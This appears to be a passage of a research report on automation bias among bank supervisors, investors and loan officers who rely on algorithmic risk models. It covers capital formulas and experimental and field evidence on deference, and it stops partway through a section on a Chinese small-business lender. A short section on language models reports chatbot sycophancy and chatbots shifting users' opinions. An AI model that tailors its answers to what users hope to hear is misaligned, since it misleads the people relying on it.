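# Automation bias in regulators and investors who rely on algorithmic risk assessments

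## What is automation bias, and why is it a concern in finance?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it among pilots and other people who work with automated equipment. In finance, the automated system is usually a risk model, a computer program that uses data and assumptions to estimate possible losses. Bank managers, investors and the public officials who supervise banks all rely on these estimates and must decide how thoroughly to check them.

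In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a bank has lent €1 billion to home buyers. Its old model estimated a 1 per cent chance that an average borrower would default within a year, and its new model estimates 0.5 per cent. Under the international rules for large banks, that change alone can cut the capital the bank must hold against these loans from about €20 million to about €12.5 million. The bank can lend against the difference or pay it out to shareholders. It sends its supervisor several hundred pages of documentation, including a chart in which the new model's forecasts closely follow past defaults. The supervisor has a handful of specialists, who would need months to rebuild the estimate. They must decide whether to approve the model or find out why the estimate fell by half.

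### Errors, and attitudes that look alike

A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. Suppose the supervisor also has a report on other banks in the same region, where late payments are rising. A supervisor who reads the report but still approves the 0.5 per cent because a tested model produced it makes a commission error if the figure is wrong. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, perhaps a tenth of the loans went to people whose income nobody verified. The model has no field for income verification, so its output carries no warning and the supervisor never asks about it.

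Both errors require the model to be wrong. Someone who accepts a correct figure without examining it has not yet made a mistake, though the habit may be the same. This report therefore uses a broader, more neutral term, "deference", for adopting a model's answer without examining how the model produced it, whether or not that is justified.

In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli and colleagues define automation bias more strictly, as deferring to a system so much that the operator overlooks or ignores evidence that it is failing. They write about public officials, and warn that an official given discretion by statute may act unlawfully by in effect handing that discretion to a machine. A bank supervisor is roughly this kind of official. If the law requires the supervisor's own judgment on a model, signing off on the bank's conclusion may not meet that requirement.

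Three other attitudes are easy to confuse with automation bias. Gsenger and Strle, who apply research on automated decisions to credit scoring, treat trust, automation bias, complacency and aversion as separate topics, and the home-loan case gives some reason to keep them apart:

- Complacency is insufficient monitoring. A supervisor who has approved this bank's models for ten years, and no longer opens the yearly test results, is complacent. Automation bias can also affect someone who does open them and then gives the model's figure more weight than the contrary evidence deserves.
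- Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a model after seeing it err. A supervisor who watched one model miss a wave of defaults might refuse all later ones, including some that predict better than loan officers do.
- Justified trust is reliance that the model's record supports. The new model may have forecast defaults well through a recession, on loans that its builders never used to construct it, and outsiders may have confirmed this.

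Aversion to machines is a reason not to assume that people generally rely on them too much. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines, and finds this pattern on the roads and in courthouses, the military and hospitals. Those settings do not include bank supervision, so the argument does not establish whether supervisors trust machines too much or too little, but it does mean that claims of over-reliance need evidence from each setting.

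Automation bias is hard to detect in regulators' approval records, because an approval letter reads the same whether the supervisor trusted the model for good reasons, had stopped paying attention, gave a computed answer too much credit or lacked the staff to do anything else.

### What a risk model takes in and gives out

The bank's model uses records of past loans, which show each borrower's income, the size of the loan against the value of the house, missed payments, and whether the borrower eventually defaulted. A statistical procedure finds which combinations of these facts tended to come before default. The model then assigns a new borrower the default rate of similar past borrowers. If 50 out of 10,000 such borrowers defaulted in a year, the new borrower's estimated chance of default within a year is 0.5 per cent.

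People decide how many years of records to use for the estimate, how late a payment must be to count as a default, and how much to add in case the future is worse than the past. If all the records come from years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell the house and repay, the estimate will be too low, and readers won't be able to tell that from the figure 0.5. They would have to find these choices in the documentation, which may not record them.

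That number is a probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. Lenders use it to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The expected loss in an average year is this probability multiplied by the amount lent and by the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults (20 per cent in this case). That loss is €1 million on the new estimate and €2 million on the old one.

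Regulators also impose a capital requirement to prepare banks for unusually bad years. This is the minimum share of its funding that a bank or insurer must hold in a form that can absorb losses. For a bank, this is mostly shareholders' money, which the bank does not have to pay back. Supervisors use the requirement to protect depositors and the wider economy from a bank's failure. Banks tend to regard it as a cost because they usually consider shareholders' money more expensive than deposits or debt.

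The common rules come from the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on standards. A bank can follow a standard table that fixes the riskiness of each type of loan. Or it can seek approval for the internal ratings-based approach, the Basel rules that let an approved bank use its own risk estimates to set its capital requirement for loans. For home loans, the capital K for each euro lent is

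K = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ) − PD ]

The bank estimates PD, the probability of default, and LGD, the share of a loan lost on default. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, which the rules fix at 0.15 for ordinary home loans. The term that starts with Φ is the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula then subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses in other ways.

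With a PD of 1 per cent, about 11 per cent of the loans default in the very bad year, and K is 2 per cent. With a PD of 0.5 per cent, about 6.7 per cent default, and K is about 1.25 per cent. These values of K give the €20 million and €12.5 million in the example, before regulators add buffers. Halving the bank's own PD estimate therefore cuts the requirement by more than a third.

Banks use a different measure, value-at-risk, for the bonds and shares they trade from day to day. It is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at 99 per cent, it should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year, but the figure does not indicate how much more. Managers use value-at-risk to limit what each trading desk may hold, and since 1996 the Basel rules have let banks use internal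 models of this kind to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses.

Investors outside the bank don't see either of these models in detail. Many of them use credit ratings, which are grades such as AAA or BB that agencies like Moody's and S&P give to show how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Pension funds and insurers use ratings to decide what they may buy, and regulators have written them into rules. When the security is a bundle of thousands of loans, the rating depends heavily on the agency's own model, so an investor who relies on the rating is indirectly relying on that model.

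Banks are supposed to check their models through validation, in which people independent of a model's builders test it. The three main federal bank regulators in the United States have revised their joint guidance on validation. PYMNTS's *Banks Can’t Outsource Judgment to Algorithms* reports that the revised guidance stresses ongoing validation and covers models that banks buy from outside vendors.

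### How legal scholars raised the concern

Concern about models in financial regulation developed after the crisis of 2007–2009, more in legal scholarship than in psychology. Gerding (2009) argued in *Code, Crash, and Open Source* that financial regulators had outsourced the job of regulating risk, from consumer lending up to global markets, to the industry's risk models. Lenders used these models to market and price loans. Other firms used them to pool the loans and sell slices to investors (securitisation), and then to price the contracts those investors used to insure themselves. Banks used them to add up the risk on their books. Gerding argued that the outsourcing made the crisis worse when the models failed.

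Gerding sorts the failures into design flaws, such as fragile assumptions and a poor grasp of how risks move together, and agency costs, which arise when people who act on behalf of others serve themselves instead. The agency costs include the way firms selected their models, the gaming of models, and the use of loans with little documentation as inputs. Financial interest was therefore part of the argument from early on. But outsourcing describes how regulators arranged their work, and it doesn't require automation bias. A regulator can follow a rule that accepts a bank's model while privately doubting every number in it.

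Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) examines the software that firms use to manage risk and comply with the law. According to Caroline Bradley's Jotwell review, published in 2009 ahead of the article itself, Bamberger argues that programmers interpret the law when they translate it into code. As a hypothetical example, a regulation might tell a bank to estimate its losses conservatively. To put this into code, a programmer has to pick a number, which turns a broad principle into a fixed rule that no legislator or regulator has seen. The bank's managers may not fully understand the choice either. Bamberger's remedies, as Bradley lists them, include more transparency, more technical expertise among regulators and more room for human judgment.

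Konina makes a similar argument in *Banks as Delegated Regulators of Technology* about Canada's largest banks, which buy compliance software from private developers. A regulation can be misread when it is translated into code without supervision, and because the software is opaque, the mistake may go unnoticed. This makes omission errors more likely, because people find it hard to question a choice they don't know anyone made.

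In *Driverless Finance*, Hilary Allen (2020) gave the broader trend of automating finance with algorithms its name. Allen is a law professor who had served on the staff of the US commission that investigated the crisis, according to a Cato Institute review of her later book. The article compares the trend with driverless cars, which companies test extensively before selling them. It calls for similar precaution with financial algorithms because they make the system faster, more complex and more uniform. Allen describes the article as a counterpoint to a literature that emphasizes the benefits and says it does not try to be even-handed, so it is better read as an account of possible failures than as evidence of how common they are.

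Drawing on the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, Allen describes "ethical fading", in which people deceive themselves about their own part in a decision and so can act selfishly while still thinking of themselves as ethical. Allen argues that handing decisions to an algorithm probably makes this easier, because people who rely on it can separate themselves from the outcome. Outsiders may also judge them more leniently. Being able to shift some of the blame to a model is therefore a possible reason to defer to it, and one that has little to do with its accuracy.

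The book *Driverless Finance* (2022) extends the case for precaution to risk management, lending and payments, and proposes a licensing regime for financial technologies. In *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism*, Allen (2025) traces the problem further back, to a faith in technology that can deter policymakers from questioning its limits.

### Two claims to test

This literature contains two separate claims: that people defer to automated risk assessments without checking them, and that they defer most readily when the answer serves their own financial interest.

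Allen (2021) argues in *‘Just Say No’ to Machine Learning in IRB Models* against letting banks use machine learning to set their capital. Computer-generated answers, Allen writes, often seem to have "in-built legitimacy", and regulators may take the mental shortcut of deferring to them. Regulators are more likely to defer when the technology is more complex, so a bank can exploit the bias by choosing the least explainable model and using it to lower its capital requirement.

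This is close to the claim that people defer most when they benefit from it, but not the same. In Allen's account, the bank has the interest and the supervisor defers. The supervisor gains nothing from a low capital figure, or at least nothing so direct. The claim about self-interest requires the same person to have the interest and to defer, such as a banker whose bonus grows as required capital shrinks, or a fund manager who wants the extra yield on a security and is glad to find it rated AAA. Gerding's agency costs and Allen's ethical fading make such behaviour plausible, but neither is a measurement of it.

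The two claims also need different evidence. To test whether people defer unduly, researchers would give them a wrong answer from a model and the means to find the error, then compare how often they find it with how often people without the model reach the right answer. To test the role of self-interest, researchers would keep the model and its answer the same and change only who profits.

Even then, a low rate of checking could have a simpler cause, such as the cost of checking. Some of the conduct that looks most like self-interested deference may not be deference either. A bank that uses a model because it knows the model understates risk has already examined the model's output carefully. Automation bias would be the wrong diagnosis, and urging the bank's staff to think harder about the model would not change what they do.

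## Why do people accept a computer's answer without checking it?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a flight simulator. Some students had a computer that was sometimes wrong and instruments that showed when it was wrong, while others had only the instruments. There are several overlapping explanations for what they and later researchers found, some with much better evidence than others. People may be saving effort or attending to other tasks. They may also treat the machine as an authority, read a single number as more exact than it is, or feel that the decision is no longer theirs.

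### The simulated flights

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took nearly constant attention. They also had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever they passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but the gauges and the map were always right. The other half had only the gauges and the map.

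Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. These misses are omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following its instructions about 65 per cent of the time on six other occasions when the gauges or the map contradicted them. There is no comparison figure for commission errors, because students without the aid had no bad advice to follow.

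The lead researcher's final report to NASA, Skitka, in *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent obeyed every one. (Its discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the six silent events at 65 per cent, but its own average of 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59 per cent, which agrees with the published error rate.)

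The aid also helped, though people who cite the experiment tend to leave this out. On the 88 events where its prompts were correct, students with the aid responded correctly to about 83, compared with 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, they scored about 89 compared with 84. Anyone who judged the aid by total performance would have kept it. The error rates of 41 and 65 per cent apply to the 12 events on which the aid failed.

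On average, the students guessed that about 82 per cent of the computer's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, even though a reliable gauge was on the same screen. They probably did not make these errors because they believed the computer was always right.

### Saving effort

"Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," Skitka and her colleagues wrote. If an instruction is usually right, most checks will only confirm it, and each one requires a glance away from the joystick.

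The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a more recent randomised trial in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the trial required extra work to correct them. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer.

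In that trial the extra work came from correcting an error rather than finding one. The difference matters for the supervisor in the home-loan example, who could strongly doubt the bank's new estimate and still find it much easier to accept. Accepting it takes one letter, while disputing it means explaining what is wrong with it to a bank that employs more modellers than the supervisor does.

The simulator results don't fit the effort explanation neatly. Students with the aid found the session as difficult as the others did, reported trying as hard, and steered no better. If they put less effort into the gauges, it isn't obvious how they used the effort they saved.

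Relying on a machine to save effort may also make later checking harder. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. They call for more research before anyone relies on such findings. But if the effect is real, some people who fail to check a machine have lost some of the skill needed to check it. By analogy, a loan officer who has not assessed a borrower by hand for ten years may be unable to tell whether a score is odd.

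### Attention drawn away by other tasks

In their 2010 review of the research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain the failure to check automated systems mainly in terms of attention. They argue that someone who oversees a system while doing other work has to divide a limited amount of attention. When the system seems reliable, they give more attention to their other work and check the underlying data less often. Because the system usually works, this usually causes no problems, which encourages them to check even less. When the system does fail, they may be looking elsewhere, or they may glance at the contrary reading without taking it in.

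This account treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process, although they may still call for different remedies.

Some of the evidence for the attention account comes from a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, summarised in *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021). Participants diagnosed faults with the help of a system that had worked well and then made a wrong recommendation. All of them were complacent to some extent, in that they sampled the available information poorly, and the commission errors occurred when complacency was high. However, if the attention account were right, one would expect Skitka's students to have steered better when the aid took over some of the monitoring, and they did not.

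Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. Studies of professionals mostly support this, though experience doesn't seem to have a consistent effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the system, but Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

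The conclusion about training may be slightly too strong. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told a second that they must verify every prompt, and taught a third about automation bias and the two kinds of error. The third group averaged 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 for the first. Telling students to verify had no reliable effect, and no form of training reduced omission errors.

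Attention could explain that difference. A trained person can be suspicious of a prompt on the screen, but when the aid gives no prompt, nothing triggers that suspicion. In the same way, a supervisor who has taken a course on automation bias might question the 0.5 per cent more closely and still never think to ask whether anyone checked the borrowers' pay slips.

### Treating the machine as an authority

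Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people conform to computers much as they conform to authority figures, partly because they think the computer is smarter than they are. For example, researchers preparing professional pilots for simulated flights reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system then reported a fire that did not exist, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

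So the pilots knew the right rule and broke it, perhaps out of obedience to the machine. Aviation Today suggests another explanation, that a pilot who has not been following events closely doubts himself before he doubts the equipment. Because a fire warning requires a quick response, a pilot may also feel that he has no time to check whether it is false.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to a computer than to a human who gives the same advice. They should if authority is the main reason people accept a computer's answer. In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more than those told that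 it came from a human expert.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence", which means adopting algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

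The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, so it is the most relevant to regulators. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. As in the earlier experiments, participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the human expert, but this time they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but the study had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal, and officials may differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

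People may be too ready to accept advice from any source, which would explain why these studies found different things. Skitka compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, and found that the advice led them to make mistakes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a person's and found no difference, but this doesn't show that people check algorithms properly. A supervisor who trusts a bank's model may be just as ready to trust a consultant's report. If so, replacing the model with a consultant would not help.

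Selective adherence also suggests that the content of advice can matter more than its source. But it involves stereotypes, and people may treat a financially convenient answer differently.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the general public, who received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. Among the public, neither the source of the advice nor its stated confidence made a statistically significant difference. The paper still reports a general lean towards automation, because people changed their answers least often when the advice came from a human analyst with low confidence.

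In a review of earlier research, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes laypeople who give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person, and cases of algorithm aversion. Overall, it concludes that algorithms influence experts' decisions, but in ways that depend heavily on context.

Some professionals resist relying on algorithms. Adensamer and colleagues cite Christin's study of criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers praised the new systems while their staff avoided using them as far as possible. They also cite De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who studied workers screening calls about possible child maltreatment while a technical fault was producing wrong risk scores. The scores influenced the workers, but on the whole the workers made sensible choices about which scores to overrule. These professionals, doing their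 real job with a faulty model, did much better than Skitka's students.

### False precision in a single number

A reader may treat the home-loan model's 0.5 per cent as a measurement, though it could be an estimate from only 50 defaults among 10,000 loans. Even if the defaults were independent, chance alone would give that estimate a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.37 to 0.66 per cent. The bank's capital requirement would then range from about €10 million to €15 million, compared with the model's answer of €12.5 million.

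The true range is wider, since defaults are not independent. When house prices fall or a large employer closes, many borrowers default together, so 10,000 loans from a few good years contain much less information than 10,000 independent loans would. The modellers' choices widen the range further.

There is little evidence that people accept the number because it comes without any stated uncertainty. If a bare figure were persuasive mainly because it looks certain, telling people that the adviser was unsure should make them more careful. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the adviser's stated confidence made little difference to the general public. One experiment on a different kind of task doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that printing a range next to the 0.5 per cent might help less than one would hope.

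There is better evidence for a related effect, in which a risk score changes what people pay attention to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises laboratory work by Green and Chen, who found that algorithmic risk assessments can alter how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. This can undermine the purpose of a policy even when predictions become more accurate. Similarly, a bank committee that sees a precise default probability for every loan might spend its meeting on those probabilities and have little time for anything the model does not estimate.

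More documentation may not cure false precision. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, reports that explanations of algorithmic advice can increase misplaced trust when they are overly simple or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Several hundred pages of model documents would presumably be demanding enough to carry this risk.

### Handing over responsibility

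After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, which is high for a questionnaire. But there were only 39 students, and they answered after the session. Someone who had just spent an hour following the aid might well say it had let them off-load responsibility, whatever their actual reason for following it.

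Skitka compares accepting a computer's answer unchecked with social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in a group than alone. The computer becomes a team member, and the human leaves part of the job to it. Her second experiment partly tests this idea. Adding a second person should increase loafing because the team is larger, but it should also help catch mistakes. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both partners had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Perhaps the two effects cancelled out, or perhaps neither was large. Many banks have a second person sign off on important decisions, and this result is a reason not to rely on that alone.

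People may also hand over responsibility deliberately. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan using an AI system's credit assessment. It notes that human decision-makers may follow the computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, or may lack the time, context or skills to do anything except approve what the system has prepared. A laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which Adensamer and colleagues cite, suggests that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person.

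This fits Allen's suggestion that relying on an algorithm lets people separate themselves from the result. It also means that some deference has little to do with poor thinking. An employee who wrongly overrides a credit model has to explain why, but one who follows it can point to the procedure. Following the model is therefore a reasonable way to protect a career, even for someone who suspects the model is wrong.

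The way an organisation divides responsibility can also discourage checking. Adensamer and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which so many parties contribute to a partly automated decision that nobody can say who is answerable for it. A bank's home-loan model might involve an outside vendor, the bank's modellers, the team that keeps the data, the people who validate the model and the supervisor who approves it. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else checked the income records. Adensamer and colleagues argue that employees who cannot examine or change a system should not be held responsible for its results. Their article does not measure how often such vacuums occur. Some experimental evidence suggests that people check more when they expect to answer for their own decisions.

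### Language models

Most of this research involves alerts, scores and short predictions. A language model can also write the reasons for an answer, or the whole memo. In their review, Bengio and colleagues find that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. They also find that how strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

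In one cited study, people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. This differs from obeying a false alarm because no instrument reading can show that an opinion is wrong, and a writer who has come to agree with a suggestion has no reason to recheck it. An analyst who drafts a credit memo this way might come to sincerely hold the chatbot's view of the borrower.

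Bengio and colleagues also describe sycophancy, in which a model's answers reflect the user's stated preferences more than the facts. A conventional model that predicts loan defaults returns the same probability whatever the loan officer hopes to see. With a chatbot, the officer's hopes can affect both the answer and the officer's willingness to accept it.

### How much carries over to finance

None of these experiments used bankers, bank supervisors or fund managers. The evidence on effort and attention comes mainly from students, pilots and medical staff. The best evidence on authority comes from Dutch participants, including civil servants, and the evidence on responsibility comes from students and from writing about organisations. The arithmetic of false precision applies directly to bank models, but the psychology behind it has little support so far in any field.

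There are also reasons to expect different error rates in finance. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was plainly a mistake. A supervisor has no such reliable source to check a model against. Rising late payments at other banks are a reason to doubt a model's 0.5 per cent default estimate, but they don't prove it wrong, and it could be sensible to give the model more weight.

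Longer timescales can both weaken and strengthen automation bias. The supervisor has months where a pilot has seconds, so competing tasks should matter less, at least for someone with few models to review. But the students saw the aid fail a dozen times in a little over an hour, and those who estimated that it had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors. Someone who approves a home-loan model during a boom may wait years for its first visible failure, and may have changed jobs by then. A risk manager on a trading floor is closer to the pilot's position, with several screens to watch and little time, and can see the next day whether losses exceeded the value-at-risk figure.

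## When is it right to defer to a model?

Accepting a model's answer unchecked is not necessarily a mistake when there is nothing reliable to check it against. If a credit model predicts defaults better than a loan officer does, an officer who follows it will make fewer mistakes than one who often overrides it. Deference can then be a sensible policy, even though it will sometimes let through an error that somebody could have caught.

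### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book arguing that simple statistical formulas predict better than human experts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) recount in *Algorithm appreciation* that experts were sceptical of such findings at the time. Robyn Dawes and others continued the work, and a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that even the simplest linear models were more accurate than individual experts. A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It can't take account of anything unusual, but unlike people, it treats the same facts the same way every time.

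Lending seems to follow the pattern. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, summarise two direct comparisons. Liu found that a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers of a Chinese small-business lender, who used less information and gave too much weight to the most striking parts of it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that automated underwriting of car loans outperformed human underwriters, who handled complex cases less well and had an incentive to set prices too low to win business. Both studies concern small loans that lenders make in large numbers, so there are many outcomes to learn from, whereas a model of a whole bank's losses in a crisis has far fewer.

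If models are often better, people who resist them should lose accuracy. Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and measured how far they then moved towards it. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163 and settles on 156.5 has moved 50 per cent of the way. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and received nearly perfect advice. They moved 45 per cent of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people.

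In another experiment, people could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate and had to choose whose estimate would count. 88 per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66 per cent chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own opinion.

The experiment most relevant to finance compared 301 laypeople with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probabilities of three business and political events. The professionals adjusted their estimates less towards the advice than laypeople did, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. On the three forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from people. The laypeople were more accurate when it was labelled as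 coming from an algorithm, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' heavy discounting of the advice.

Three forecasts are weak evidence for a conclusion about expertise, and the advice wasn't very accurate. Logg and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice gave a 20 per cent chance to an event that did not happen, and chances of 12 and 54 per cent to two events that did, so it scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.5. The experiment is decent evidence that experienced forecasters discount advice, but it can't show how much accuracy they would lose by ignoring a model with a strong record.

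### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following a model's wrong answer, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. A reviewer who can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones will do some of both.

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 90 of 100 loan applications. A reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overrides 6 of its right answers, leaving 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right answers. The bank would have done better without the reviewer, who over-relied on the model 6 times and under-relied on it 6 times.

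This reviewer isn't incompetent. They overrode 40 per cent of the wrong answers and less than 7 per cent of the right ones, which makes them six times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. The trouble is that there were nine times as many right answers to object to. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer overrides, then review improves accuracy only if

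c / w > p / (1 − p)

With a model that is right 80 times in 100, the threshold falls from nine to four. The same reviewer would catch 8 of the 20 errors, wrongly override about 5 right answers and raise the number of right answers to nearly 83. With a model that is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer would have to be at least 99 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one to avoid making the results worse. How often reviewers override a model is therefore not enough to tell whether they are using good judgement or showing automation bias.

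Counting errors is only appropriate if they all cost the same, and in lending they usually don't. Suppose the four errors the reviewer caught were approvals of borrowers who would have defaulted, at a cost of €40,000 each, while the six wrong overrides turned away good customers worth €2,000 each. The reviewer has then saved the bank €160,000 and cost it €12,000, and is worth having despite the lower accuracy.

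It is also harder to say when a probability is wrong. If a borrower given a 0.5 per cent chance of default does default, the estimate may still have been right. The bank can only judge it by checking whether about 50 in 10,000 similar loans default in a year.

### Where people add something

Several studies have tested whether people can improve on a model while doing their real jobs. The call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discussed earlier, decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool also displayed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to read parts of a family's history as zero and display the wrong score.

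*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. Workers investigated 66 per cent of flagged reports, but only 57 per cent of those flagged in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results suggest that they judged well, since the county offered the family services after more than half of the investigations in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

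A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the tool should have displayed, though that score may also have been a poor prediction. The fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a later analysis under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regressions to adjust for some of these differences. They again found strong evidence that workers avoided omission errors. They also found a hint of commission errors when the tool displayed a flag by mistake, but there were only 41 such reports and the effect was not statistically significant.

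The child welfare workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had two advantages that a bank supervisor may lack. They could hear the allegation and open the family's records, so they did not depend on the score to judge the case. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the study leaves open whether people who started later would do as well.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that people and models can work well together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection teams access to a risk score for a random selection of 4,681 reports. Children in that group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not follow the score mechanically. The agency could not legally let the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills simulated its decisions, and they estimate that teams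 with the score also did better than the score alone would have. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a trial with 4,752 reports, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found that supervisors who saw a score directed more services to the children at highest risk, and that later reports of maltreatment fell.

Other caseworkers may use scores too little. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports, some of them with scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle and those that contradicted their own view. A high score changed a decision only twice. The transcripts don't show whether the caseworkers relied on the scores too little or were right to object that the tool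 had little information about a family's present situation.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports that the share of cases analysts completed on time at Peru's environmental enforcement agency was 5 percentage points lower when an algorithm assigned the cases instead of a manager. The algorithm did not estimate risk, so the result is limited evidence about risk models, but it does suggest that managers knew something useful that the algorithm did not take into account.

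### Loan officers who revise an AI's recommendation

Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

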